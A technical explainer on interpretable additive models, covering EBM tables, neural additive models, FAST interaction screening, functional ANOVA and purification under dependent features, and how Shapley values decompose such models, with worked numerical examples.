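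By default, the software trains 14 models on different random splits, each with 15% of the cases held out, and averages their curves. Averaging makes the graphs smoother, and the spread among the 14 models provides the error bars. Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* describes a further level of bagging inside each model. It is off by default because the recommended setting of 20 inner bags would make training take about 20 times as long.

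The finished model is a set of tables. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* gives an example trained on three cases, each with a country, a number and an outcome: Peru and 7 with an outcome of 450, Fiji and 8 with 550, and Peru and 9 with 350. The software cuts the number at 7.5 and 8.5, which gives three bins. The model's constant is 450. The country table contains +84.6 for Fiji and −42.3 for Peru, and the number table contains +42.3, +15.4 and −57.7 for the three bins, from lowest to highest. For Fiji and 8, the prediction is 450 + 84.6 + 15.4 = 550. A new case with Fiji and 9.2 would get 450 + 84.6 − 57.7, or about 477. Each table also has an entry for missing values and one for values that did not appear in training.

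Greenwell points out that ordinary boosting can ignore an irrelevant feature, but an EBM includes a term for every feature. On an insurance dataset with 85 features, the default settings at the time produced 85 curves and 77 heat maps. The current default for classification, three pairs per feature, would produce 255 heat maps.

Experts sometimes know that a curve should only rise or only fall. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) mentions a variant, CGA2M+, that enforces such constraints on selected features. The EBM software can also enforce them during training, but InterpretML recommends adjusting the curve afterwards. With a constraint during training, a correlated feature may make up for what the constrained curve cannot express, which makes the violation harder to notice. Adjusting afterwards changes only the curve, so pairwise terms that include the same feature can still violate the constraint.

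### One small network per feature

In a neural additive model, gradient descent trains the networks for all the features at the same time. Every network is adjusted to reduce the prediction error of their sum, so the features are not fitted one after another in a repeating order. Agarwal and colleagues tried two designs for each feature's network, one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and one with a single layer of 1,024 specially designed units.

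They designed these units because ordinary networks tend to learn curves that are too smooth. To show this, they took 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for each, and generated 100 yes-or-no outcomes at every value. An accurate curve has to jump from one value to the next. After 10,000 passes through the data, an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units had still learned a fairly smooth curve. The training procedure caused the problem, since it disappeared when each update used all the data instead of a small batch.

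Their exp-centred unit computes

h(x) = f(eʷ(x − b)),

where w and b are learned and f is a function that stays at zero for negative inputs and levels off at a fixed maximum. With w = 4, the input to f changes by about 55 for each unit of x, and raising w by 1 multiplies this by 2.7. A moderate change in w can therefore produce a near-vertical jump, while the ceiling on f limits the jump to a small range of x. Networks with these units fitted the artificial data much better.

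Most real curves are smooth with a few jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues also had to regularize the new units. They randomly switched off units during training and penalized large weights. They also penalized each network's output, which keeps its curve close to zero unless the data support a larger effect. They sometimes dropped an entire feature network from an update, which encourages the model to spread an effect across correlated features.

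Proponents of neural additive models argue that networks are easier than trees to run on specialized hardware and to extend to several outcomes at once. They add that accurate tree-based GAMs needed millions of trees for each curve, compared with an ensemble of 10 to 100 networks. A neural additive model can include a pairwise term by adding a network with two inputs, but with many features there are far too many pairs to give each one a network. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) addresses this by adding a layer that selects features.

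### Choosing pairs in a GA2M

In their 2013 paper, Lou and colleagues start from a thorough but slow procedure. Fit the best model with the terms selected so far and compute its residuals. For every remaining pair, fit a function of the two variables to those residuals. Add the pair that reduces the error most, refit the whole model, and continue until accuracy stops improving. With many features, each round would require a huge number of fits just to add one pair. Their practical version takes four steps:

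1. Fit the best first-order model.
2. Score every pair on the residuals with a quick approximation called FAST.
3. Keep the K pairs with the best scores, where K depends on the available computing power.
4. Use boosting to fit functions of those pairs to the residuals, while the one-variable curves stay fixed.

The last step needs a special kind of tree. An ordinary tree chooses one cut at a time, starting with a cut on a single feature. After step 1, no such cut reduces the error any further, so the first cut would be random. Lou and colleagues instead try every cut on one feature, find the best separate cut on the other feature for each side of that cut, and keep the best combination of three cuts. They repeat the search with the features swapped and use the better tree.

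### The FAST score

Without fitting a pair's function in full, FAST estimates how much the pair could reduce the error. It places one cut on each variable, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts each case's residual as the average in its quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the lowest squared error.

If quadrant r contains w_r cases whose residuals sum to t_r, its average is t_r/w_r, and the squared error after using the four averages is

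Σ (residual)² − (t₁²/w₁ + t₂²/w₂ + t₃²/w₃ + t₄²/w₄).

The first sum is the same for every pair, so the expression in brackets, which is the drop in squared error, is enough to rank the pairs.

Suppose a first-order model has already accounted for the separate effects of age and a drug among 100 patients. Its squared residuals sum to 500, and one pair of cuts divides the patients into the following quadrants.

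| Quadrant | Cases | Sum of residuals | Average | Drop in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or younger, no drug | 40 | +24 | +0.6 | 14.4 |
| 65 or younger, drug | 10 | −24 | −2.4 | 57.6 |
| Over 65, no drug | 20 | −24 | −1.2 | 28.8 |
| Over 65, drug | 30 | +24 | +0.8 | 19.2 |

The squared error falls by a total of 120, to 380. Using age or the drug alone would not reduce it at all, because the residuals sum to zero in each age group and both with and without the drug. The mixed difference of the four averages is 0.6 + 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 5.

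The score also depends on how many cases the interaction affects. If only one younger patient took the drug and 49 did not, the same mixed difference of 5 would reduce the squared error by only about 23.

FAST is quick because it doesn't go through the data again for each combination of cuts. For each feature, it stores cumulative histograms, which are running totals of the residuals and the number of cases up to each bin. For each pair of features, it builds a table of the same totals for the quadrant below both cuts, filled row by row from the entries already computed. It then subtracts to get the totals for the other three quadrants. In the example, the algorithm needs to find only the first sum, +24. The residuals of the younger patients total 0, so the second sum must be −24, and the other two follow in the same way.

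With b bins per feature and N data points, each pair takes on the order of b² + N steps, for one pass through the data and one through the table. With 256 bins there are 65,025 combinations of cuts, and rescanning 10,000 data points for each would take about 650 million steps. The tables reduce this to roughly 75,000.

### How well FAST finds true interactions

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 points from an artificial function of ten variables, whose terms include π^(x₁x₂)·√(2x₃), log(x₃ + x₅) and x₂x₇. Eleven of the 45 pairs interact, and FAST ranked ten of them at the top. It ranked the eleventh, (x₈, x₁₀), below (x₁, x₇), a pair that does not interact. The interaction between x₈ and x₁₀ is close to the limit of what can be detected from the data, since Sorokina and colleagues had found x₈ to be a weak feature and did not count its pairs as interactions with 5,000 points.

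Two other methods ranked all 11 pairs correctly. One fits a model with every pairwise term and tests the significance of each term. The other, the Additive Groves method of Sorokina and colleagues, compares a model that is allowed to include a given interaction with one that is not. FAST took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the first-order model, and spent less than one second on the ranking. The other two methods were three to four orders of magnitude slower, and a single run of Additive Groves took almost a week.

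Alternatives that need less computation performed worse. GUIDE also uses four quadrants, but it always cuts at the medians and counts only how many residuals are positive or negative. It was significantly less accurate than FAST, as was Friedman and Popescu's measure based on partial dependence. Lou and colleagues also tried fitting ordinary trees to the residuals and counting how often features appeared together along the same path, but high counts did not correspond well to true interactions.

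FAST needs a lot of data when there are many features. In a second test, Lou and colleagues generated random functions and measured average precision, which is 1 when every interacting pair ranks above every other pair. With ten features and a million data points, FAST usually scored 1. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and FAST needed about a million points or more to exceed 0.7. Their method of generating the functions implies that roughly a quarter of the pairs interacted, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.25. FAST performed poorly when there were fewer data points than pairs, as is common in medicine. About eight bins per feature worked best. Fewer bins can hide an interaction, and more bins make it easier to mistake noise for one.

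A rough ranking of pairs can still help. On a physics dataset with almost 80 features, the first-order model had an error rate of 28.8%. Adding 1,000 randomly chosen pairs didn't change it, while adding the top 1,000 pairs from FAST reduced it to 28.2%.

### Correlated features and false pairs

Correlation can make two features appear to interact when they don't. In the earlier example, log(x₁² x₃) + x₂x₃, only x₂ and x₃ interact. But if x₁ is almost equal to x₃, then x₁x₂ is almost equal to x₂x₃, and the residuals form nearly the same pattern for both pairs. Any method that scores pairs one at a time has this problem.

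Lou and colleagues argue that a few false pairs do little harm, because fitting all the pairs together reduces the weight of the false ones. They tested this on their ten-variable function by making x₆, which has no effect on the outcome, strongly correlated with x₁. FAST then included the false pair (x₂, x₆) in its top 20. As boosting fitted the 20 pairs, the weight of (x₂, x₆) fell quickly, because the true pair (x₁, x₂) accounts for the same pattern more accurately. The test was fairly lenient, because a list of 20 has room for all 11 true pairs and is therefore likely to include the true counterpart of a false pair.

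A shorter list can leave out true pairs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) simulated data with 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. These ten and ten of the irrelevant features had pairwise correlations of 0.5. One of their formulas contained eight interacting pairs, and the list had room for ten. Even with 500,000 cases, both methods that used FAST missed two of the true pairs and instead listed false pairs that resembled the stronger interactions.

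Correlation also weakens the signal of the true pairs, because the curves absorb part of an interaction before the search begins. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then 0.4x₁² + 0.4x₂² explains 64% of the variance of the product x₁x₂, and only 36% remains in the residuals.

Holding the curves fixed makes this harder to repair. In an example from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, x₁₈ was irrelevant but correlated with features that interacted, and the EBM gave it a clear U-shaped or arched curve. If no selected pair includes x₁₈, the second stage cannot remove this false effect, but refitting the curves can. When Hu and colleagues fitted the one-variable curves again after the pairs, the new curve for x₁₈ almost cancelled the old one.

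### Later selection methods

GAMI-Net, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this with a final stage of joint training. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the method first trains a network for each feature and removes those that contribute little. It then ranks the candidate pairs with FAST, trains a two-input network for each of the top K, and removes the weak ones. Finally, it retrains the remaining curves and pairwise terms together. It also uses a penalty to keep each pairwise function nearly uncorrelated with the curves of its two features.

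GAMI-Net considers a pair only if at least one of its features was kept in the first stage. This makes the search shorter and the model easier to read, but it rules out some real interactions. For example, if the outcome depends only on whether two fair coin tosses match, neither toss has an effect of its own, so the method would remove both and never consider the pair.

Hu and colleagues replaced FAST in a method they called GAMI-Tree in 2022 and GAMI-Lin-T in 2023. For each pair, they split the cases on one feature with a tree of depth two and fit a flexible line to the other feature in each leaf. They then swap the two features and keep the better of the two fits. After fitting the best pairs, they go back to fitting the curves, search for pairs again, and repeat this up to five times. On 100,000 cases with 50 features, one search took about two seconds.

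The more flexible fit helps with interactions that change direction several times. For example, two variables might divide the data into a four-by-four checkerboard of equally large groups, with residuals of +1 on one colour and −1 on the other. A function of the two variables could remove all of the squared error, but the best choice of one cut per variable removes only a ninth, because the positive and negative squares mostly cancel within each quadrant. In one of the simulations, two of the four interactions involved sine waves. With correlated features, the EBM and GAMI-Net missed both of these, while GAMI-Lin-T found all four interactions.

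Repeating the search was important too. In the simulation with eight interacting pairs, GAMI-Lin-T also missed two of them in its first round. Once the model had accounted for the stronger interactions, pairs that only resembled them no longer scored well, and the two missing pairs ranked highest in the second round. In another simulation with correlated features, Hu and colleagues reported in 2022 that further rounds lowered the average squared error on new data from 0.609 to 0.317, of which noise alone contributed 0.25. The EBM's error was 0.900. These comparisons come from the developers of GAMI-Lin-T, and the EBMs in them predate the greedy steps of 2024.

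The advantage was much smaller on real data. Hu and colleagues fitted the models to a million home mortgages to predict which loans would get into trouble. FAST did not select the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score, which experts consider plausible and GAMI-Lin-T ranked among its top four. It did select several pairs that included a sign of late payment found in only 0.2% of the data. The methods were almost equally accurate, so comparing their predictive accuracy would not have shown which pairs were more sensible.

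GAMI-Lin-T ends with "purification", which moves one-variable effects out of the pairwise functions and into the curves. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that EBMs omit this step, but *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes it as part of EBM training. The software may have changed in between. Release notes from January 2025, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, mention a purification function.

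Some methods choose interactions without a separate ranking step. Zhang and colleagues describe models that start with all the interactions and use a penalty to set most of them to exactly zero. GRAND-SLAMIN' learns which pairs to include while it trains its trees, and Koike's model (2026) does the same with its hill-shaped functions. Sparse interaction additive networks find interactions of more than two variables by approximating mixed derivatives with finite differences. Jia and colleagues (2026) select interactions by distilling a foundation model, a large model already trained on other data.

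None of these methods determines how many pairs a model should have. InterpretML's documentation advises users to choose the number mainly for interpretability, and suggests starting with more pairs than they want and dropping the less important ones. For regression, accuracy tends to improve up to about 25 to 50 pairs per feature, which the documentation describes as too many to interpret. The default is five per feature, which is enough to include every possible pair when there are 11 features or fewer.

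## Why can one function with interactions be split into parts in many ways?

When a model contains a pairwise term, different sets of graphs can give the same predictions. For example, any function of x₁ can be subtracted from the heat map for x₁ and x₂ and added to the curve for x₁ without changing a prediction. The graphs of a GA2M therefore mean little without a rule for dividing the function among them. The usual rule is the functional ANOVA, which gives a unique split for a given distribution of the features, though a different distribution can give the same model different graphs.

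### What can move between graphs

For any function h of x₁,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)].

In the invented hospital model, the age curve rises by 0.7 between ages 45 and 85, and the heat map brings the total rise to 1.4 with low blood pressure and 0.6 without it. If we move the whole age curve into the heat map, the age curve becomes flat and the heat map rises by 1.4 in the row for low blood pressure and 0.6 in the other. We could also make the age curve fall by 1.0 and the heat map rise by 2.4 and 1.6. Each patient's predicted risk is the same in all three versions, but a reader who looked only at the age curve would conclude that age raises the risk, has no effect or lowers it, depending on the version.

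First-order models don't have this problem when the features vary freely. If f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) equals g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) for every combination of values, then f₁(x₁) − g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂) − f₂(x₂). The left side does not depend on x₂ and the right side does not depend on x₁, so both are constant. The two splits can therefore differ only by a constant added to one curve and subtracted from the other, and centring the curves fixes that constant. If x₂ always equals x₁, however, any function can be added to one curve and subtracted from the other without changing the sum. Strongly correlated features cause a milder form of this ambiguity.

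Centring is not enough when there are interactions. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for models with a product term. For example, for any numbers α and β,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −αβ + (1 + β)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β).

With α = β = −1, both one-variable terms disappear. With α = 0 and β = 5, the same function is written as 6x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ − 5). If the features are independent and have mean zero, every term in this version averages to zero, just as in the original, but the slope of the one-variable term in x₁ is 6 instead of 1.

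Their simplest example uses two features with values 0 and 1. The product x₁x₂ is then the logical AND, which is 1 only when both features are 1. It also equals x₁ + x₂ minus the logical OR, which is 1 when at least one feature is 1. In the first form, the features have an effect only together, while in the second, each feature adds 1 on its own when it is 1, and the interaction is negative.

The mixed difference of a pair of variables is the same in every version of a GA2M. The curves contribute nothing to it, so it comes entirely from that pair's heat map, and moving one-variable functions between the curves and the heat map cannot change it. For the product, it is 1 in both forms. A reader can therefore rely on a mixed difference calculated from a heat map, but not on the height or slope of a single row.

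### The rule for independent features

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent variables. Rahman (2014), in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, states the condition that each component except the constant must average to zero over each of its own variables, whatever the values of the others. For a pairwise term, this means every row and column of the heat map must average to zero. No function of x₁ alone can then remain in the heat map, because it would make some row averages nonzero.

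This condition determines all the components, starting with the lowest order. The constant is the average of f. The curve for x₁ is the average of f among cases with a given value of x₁, minus the constant. With independent features, this is the centred partial dependence curve. The pairwise term is what remains after subtracting the constant and both curves, and higher-order terms follow in the same way.

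Take f = x₁x₂ again, and suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability p. The average of f is p². When x₁ is 1 the average is p, and when x₁ is 0 it is 0, so the curve for x₁ is p(x₁ − p). The full decomposition is

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

With p = 0.5, the constant is 0.25, the curves are 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) and 0.5(x₂ − 0.5), and the interaction is (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). With p = 0.9, each curve has slope 0.9. The table lists the constant, the two curves and the interaction in that order.

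| x₁, x₂ | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.81 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.81 − 0.09 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1 |

Both slopes are correct. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise. The slope is the average of these effects over the population, so it equals the share of cases in which x₂ is 1. No individual case has an effect of 0.5 or 0.9. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* describes the curve from such a split as a feature's "sole and total contribution", but that is true only of the feature's average effect, and the rest of x₁'s effect is in the heat map.

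When the features are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. This is why the method shares a name with the analysis of variance. In the example, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance if p is 0.1, a third if p is 0.5 and 5% if p is 0.9. The function has order two in each case, but the strength of its interaction depends on the population.

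The anchored decomposition, used earlier to prove the test for interaction order, is the extreme case where all the probability is on a single point. The formula leaves x₁x₂ as a pure interaction with flat curves when p = 0, but gives both curves a slope of 1 when p = 1.

### Hooker's rule for dependent features

Hoeffding's rule treats the features as independent, so when they are dependent it gives weight to combinations that rarely occur, as partial dependence plots do. To avoid this, Giles Hooker proposed a version of the functional ANOVA in 2007 that uses the joint distribution of the features. According to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), Charles Stone's 1994 work already contained the underlying principle, and Hooker turned it into an optimization problem.

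Hooker's rule requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own variables. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ must therefore average to zero among cases that share the same value of x₁, and likewise for x₂. The rule applies only to nested sets of variables, so the curves for x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with each other.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 half of the time, but agree in 80% of cases. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each. For the weighted rows and columns of the heat map to sum to zero, the interaction has to be inversely proportional to these probabilities, with alternating signs. Its mixed difference must still be 1. The only solution is +0.1 where the features agree and −0.4 where they differ, which gives

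x₁x₂ = 0.4 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + interaction.

The curves have the same slopes as with independent features, but the interaction now accounts for a sixth of the variance instead of a third. The interaction is four times as large for the rare combinations as for the common ones, so the strongest colours in the heat map are where there are fewest data. Of the total variance of 0.24, the interaction contributes 0.04, the two curves together contribute 0.125, and the correlation between the curves contributes the remaining 0.075, which belongs to neither feature alone. Rahman's numerical examples show that changing the correlations can change which variables rank as most important.

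Applying the recipe for independent features to these data gives misleading results. The average of x₁x₂ is 0.8 among cases with x₁ = 1 and 0 among those with x₁ = 0, so the curve for x₁ would have a slope of 0.8. Because most cases with x₁ = 1 also have x₂ = 1, this curve includes part of the effect of x₂. The interaction has to correct for the overlap between the curves, which makes it negatively correlated with f. Adding it to the constant without the curves would raise the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.51. Enouen and Liu describe a similar effect for the function x + xy. As the correlation between x and y increased, the one-variable effects grew and the interaction weakened, until adding the interaction on its own made predictions worse. Under Hooker's rule, adding the interaction between two features cannot make predictions worse, because its covariance with f equals its variance,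 which is never negative.

A unique split also requires some variation in the data. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under two conditions. The first rules out cases where some features exactly determine others. If x₁ and x₂ always agree, for example, then x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case, and the effect could belong to either feature's curve. The second condition is more technical and rules out dependence that comes arbitrarily close to such exact dependence.

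### Purification

The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues, called purification, computes the functional ANOVA of a tree-based model, such as an EBM, by moving averages between the model's tables:

1. Start with the tables that have the most variables. In a GA2M, these are the heat maps.
2. Subtract the weighted average of each row from that row, and add it to the curve of the row's feature.
3. Do the same for each column, and repeat both steps until every row and column averages to zero.
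4. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

For a table of three variables, one would first move its averages into the pairwise tables. Each step subtracts a number from one part of the function and adds it to another, so the predictions do not change.

For x₁x₂ with equal weights, the table starts with a 1 for (1, 1) and zeros elsewhere. The row for x₁ = 1 averages 0.5, and moving this into the curve for x₁ leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the row. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Moving these into the curve for x₂ leaves +0.25 where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ. A single pass therefore gives the interaction (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5).

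With dependent features, correcting the columns partly undoes the correction to the rows. In the example with 80% agreement, the slope in x₁ is 0.8 after the first pass, 0.61 after the second and 0.54 after the third, converging to 0.5. In tests on randomly generated tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first pass moved almost everything that had to be moved. Strong correlation slows the process. With the example's correlation of 0.6, each pass removes 64% of the remaining error, but with a correlation of 0.95, each would remove only about 10%.

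### How purification changed the graphs of real models

Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to GA2Ms and to ordinary boosted trees of depth two, which are also additive models of order two. A GA2M fits its curves before its pairwise terms, so most one-variable effects are already in the curves and the algorithm has less to move. Boosted trees don't fit the curves first, so they can leave much of a feature's effect in the pairwise terms.

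One dataset covered defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Before purification, many one-variable effects in a model of boosted depth-two trees had the opposite sign to those in the other models. After purification, its effects agreed much better with those of the GAMs and GA2Ms. Someone auditing the unpurified model for bias could have misjudged the direction of an effect even with an accurate copy of the model's numbers.

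On California house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Purification makes the graphs well defined, but they can still be hard to read, because a purified heat map omits whatever the separate curves for latitude and longitude explain. To get a map of prices like Shalizi's, one would have to add both curves back in.

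The third dataset concerned deaths in intensive care. In the GA2M, purification barely changed the curve for age, but it clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, which appeared in many interactions. Some one-variable effects had therefore ended up in the heat maps even though the curves were fitted first. The shape of the purified nitrogen curve near a value of 50 depended on the choice of weights. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the model's predictions, this noise must have been in the heat maps before.

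The same problem can distort research on interactions. In 2016 Wright, Ziegler and König used several artificial formulas to test whether random forests could detect interactions between genetic variants. One, labelled "interaction only", was x₁x₂, and another, "synergistic", was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification with equal weights, the two formulas have the same interaction, and their one-variable slopes are 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, so even the "interaction only" formula had substantial one-variable effects. Lengerich and colleagues concluded that the results were less discouraging than they had seemed. The forests were better at finding an interaction when its features also had strong effects of their own.

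### Work on dependent features since 2025

Purification depends on how often each combination of feature values occurs. These frequencies are manageable to estimate for a GA2M, because each heat map requires only the joint frequencies of two features. A full-complexity ensemble of deep trees requires the joint frequencies of many features at once, which are very hard to estimate.

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, avoids estimating them. For each tree, the algorithm extends every cut across the whole range of the data to form a grid. It then requires each component to average to zero within the strips and cells of the grid, rather than at every exact value, and finds the components by least squares from a sample of cases. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases. Because each tree has its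 own grid, the components of the whole ensemble satisfy Hooker's rule only approximately.

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) point out that this method is limited to shallow trees and assumes that no leaf is empty. They give an explicit formula for any model whose features are all categorical. The formula is built from functions that equal +1, −1 or 0, divided by the probability of the corresponding combination of feature values. The inverse probabilities in the example with 80% agreement are the simplest case. Solving for all the components at once is practical up to about 10,000 possible combinations. When some combinations never occur, the formula can give more than one decomposition, and they prefer the one with the simplest terms.

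*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the idea to continuous features by dividing products of polynomials by the joint density of the features involved. Averaging such a function over the data cancels the density, and each polynomial integrates to zero by itself, so Hooker's condition holds automatically. The decomposition's coefficients can then be estimated by regression. The theory assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges has a density above some positive minimum, which excludes data with impossible combinations. Ferrere and colleagues also leave open how fast the estimates improve with more data. A month later, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which uses Bénard's algorithm, still called the practical computation "a difficult and open problem".

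Another approach builds the rule into the model before training. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues describe additive models based on Gaussian processes, which predict with a probability distribution over functions. The models use a modified similarity measure for each feature, so that every component averages to zero. Because the modification treats one feature at a time, it follows the rule for independent features and ignores their joint distribution.

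### Which distribution to choose

Lengerich and colleagues compare three sets of weights. Uniform weights count every cell of a heat map equally, so they give the average effect over all combinations of bins, including combinations that no patient has. This average doesn't depend on who is in the data, but it depends on where the software places the bins, because a bin that covers a few extreme values counts as much as one that covers half of the patients.

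Empirical weights are proportional to the number of training cases in each cell. They allow statements such as "among patients like these, a higher age raises the log odds by 0.9 on average". If the hospital's patients change, the curves must be redrawn even if the model stays the same. Empty cells also cause problems. Suppose no case has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Then x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 in every case, and with empirical weights the purified heat map is zero everywhere except for a value of 1 in the empty cell, so the model has an interaction that no case in the data shows. With uniform weights, the heat map would contain +0.25 and −0.25 as before, and a reader would think the interaction affects everybody.

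The third option, called Laplace weights, adds the uniform and empirical weights so that no cell has a weight of zero. This makes the calculation more stable, but it also means averaging over a mixture of real and imaginary cases.

Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the correct choice, but note that it is seldom known. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) covers the case where analysts have several plausible distributions. If they cannot say how likely each is, they are left with a separate decomposition for each.

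The true distribution is the right choice for describing average effects in one population. To compare two hospitals' models, however, an analyst should use the same weights for both, or differences between the patients will look like differences between the models. A doctor who wants to know how one patient differs from a typical case could use that typical case as the anchor. Anyone who publishes a curve from a model with interactions should report the distribution used to compute it.

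## When do Shapley values reproduce the parts of an additive model?

A Shapley value is one feature's share of a single prediction. Analysts use Shapley values mainly to explain full-complexity models, which have no curves to read. In a first-order model, a feature's Shapley value equals the height of its centred curve, provided the calculation handles unknown features suitably. In a model with interactions, the value also includes an equal share of every interaction that involves the feature, so it combines several component functions.

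### From cooperative games to predictions

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP, with the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which is the expected prediction when we know only the features in S. This is the average prediction when S is empty and the model's actual prediction when S contains every feature.

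Imagine revealing a case's features one at a time. Each feature changes the expected prediction by an amount that may depend on which features came before it. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. With d features, this is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain feature i. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write this out for three features. The change has a weight of 1/3 when the feature comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

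Shapley proved that only this formula has four properties, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list as efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and linearity. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Symmetry means that features that always contribute equally get equal credit. The dummy player property means that a feature that never changes the expected prediction gets no credit. Linearity means that if two models are added together, so are their credits.

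In the earlier product x₁x₂, the Shapley value of x₁ depends on x₂ as well as x₁. Each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected prediction is 0.25 if we know neither feature, 0.5 if we know one and 1 if we know both. Revealing x₁ first adds 0.25 and revealing it second adds 0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, revealing x₁ first still adds 0.25, but revealing it second adds nothing because x₂ = 0 already makes the product zero. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 0.125.

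### What it means not to know a feature

The formula doesn't specify how to average over the unknown features. The observational value function averages the predictions for cases that share the known values. The interventional value function sets the known features to their given values in every case and then averages the predictions, as a partial dependence plot does. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) call these versions conditional and marginal, and confirm that they are equal when the features are independent.

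The observational and interventional versions differ when the features are dependent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ agree in 80% of cases, as in the earlier example. Given x₁ = 1, the expected product is 0.8 in the observational version, because x₂ is then 1 in 80% of cases. It is 0.5 in the interventional version, which averages over x₂ without conditioning on x₁. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.2 in the observational version and 0.05 in the interventional one.

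Despite its name, the interventional version intervenes only on the model's inputs. Enouen and Liu point out in *INSTASHAP* that it concerns what would change the model's prediction, which is different from what would change the outcome in the world. In their survey, they blame many unnecessary debates on confusion between being true to the model and being true to the data.

One can also fill in the unknown features from a single reference case, called a baseline. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.5 if both features are 0 in the baseline, and 0 if both are 1. Herren and colleagues show that using several baselines gives the average of their separate Shapley values. In this example the four possible baselines give 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, which again average 0.375.

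### Each value function fixes a decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg connect Shapley values to additive models through the value function. They require that v equals the prediction when we know every feature, and that v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. Both the observational and the interventional version meet this condition. Every such value function splits the model into the components

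f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L),

where L runs over all subsets of S. This is the alternating sum from the test for interaction order, with expected predictions in place of the model's outputs. For one feature, it is the change from the average prediction when we learn that feature alone. For two, it is what we learn from both together beyond what each adds alone. Bordt and von Luxburg call the sum of all these components the Shapley-GAM.

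The Shapley value then has a simple form:

φ_i = f_i + ½ (all pairwise terms with i) + ⅓ (all three-way terms with i) + … + (1/d) f_{1…d}.

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its features. In the example, the curve for x₁ is 0.25 high at x₁ = 1, and the interaction is +0.25 if x₂ = 1 and −0.25 if x₂ = 0. Adding half of the interaction to the curve gives 0.375 and 0.125, as before. Michel Grabisch published the equal-share formula in game theory in 1997, and several groups later rediscovered versions of it for machine learning.

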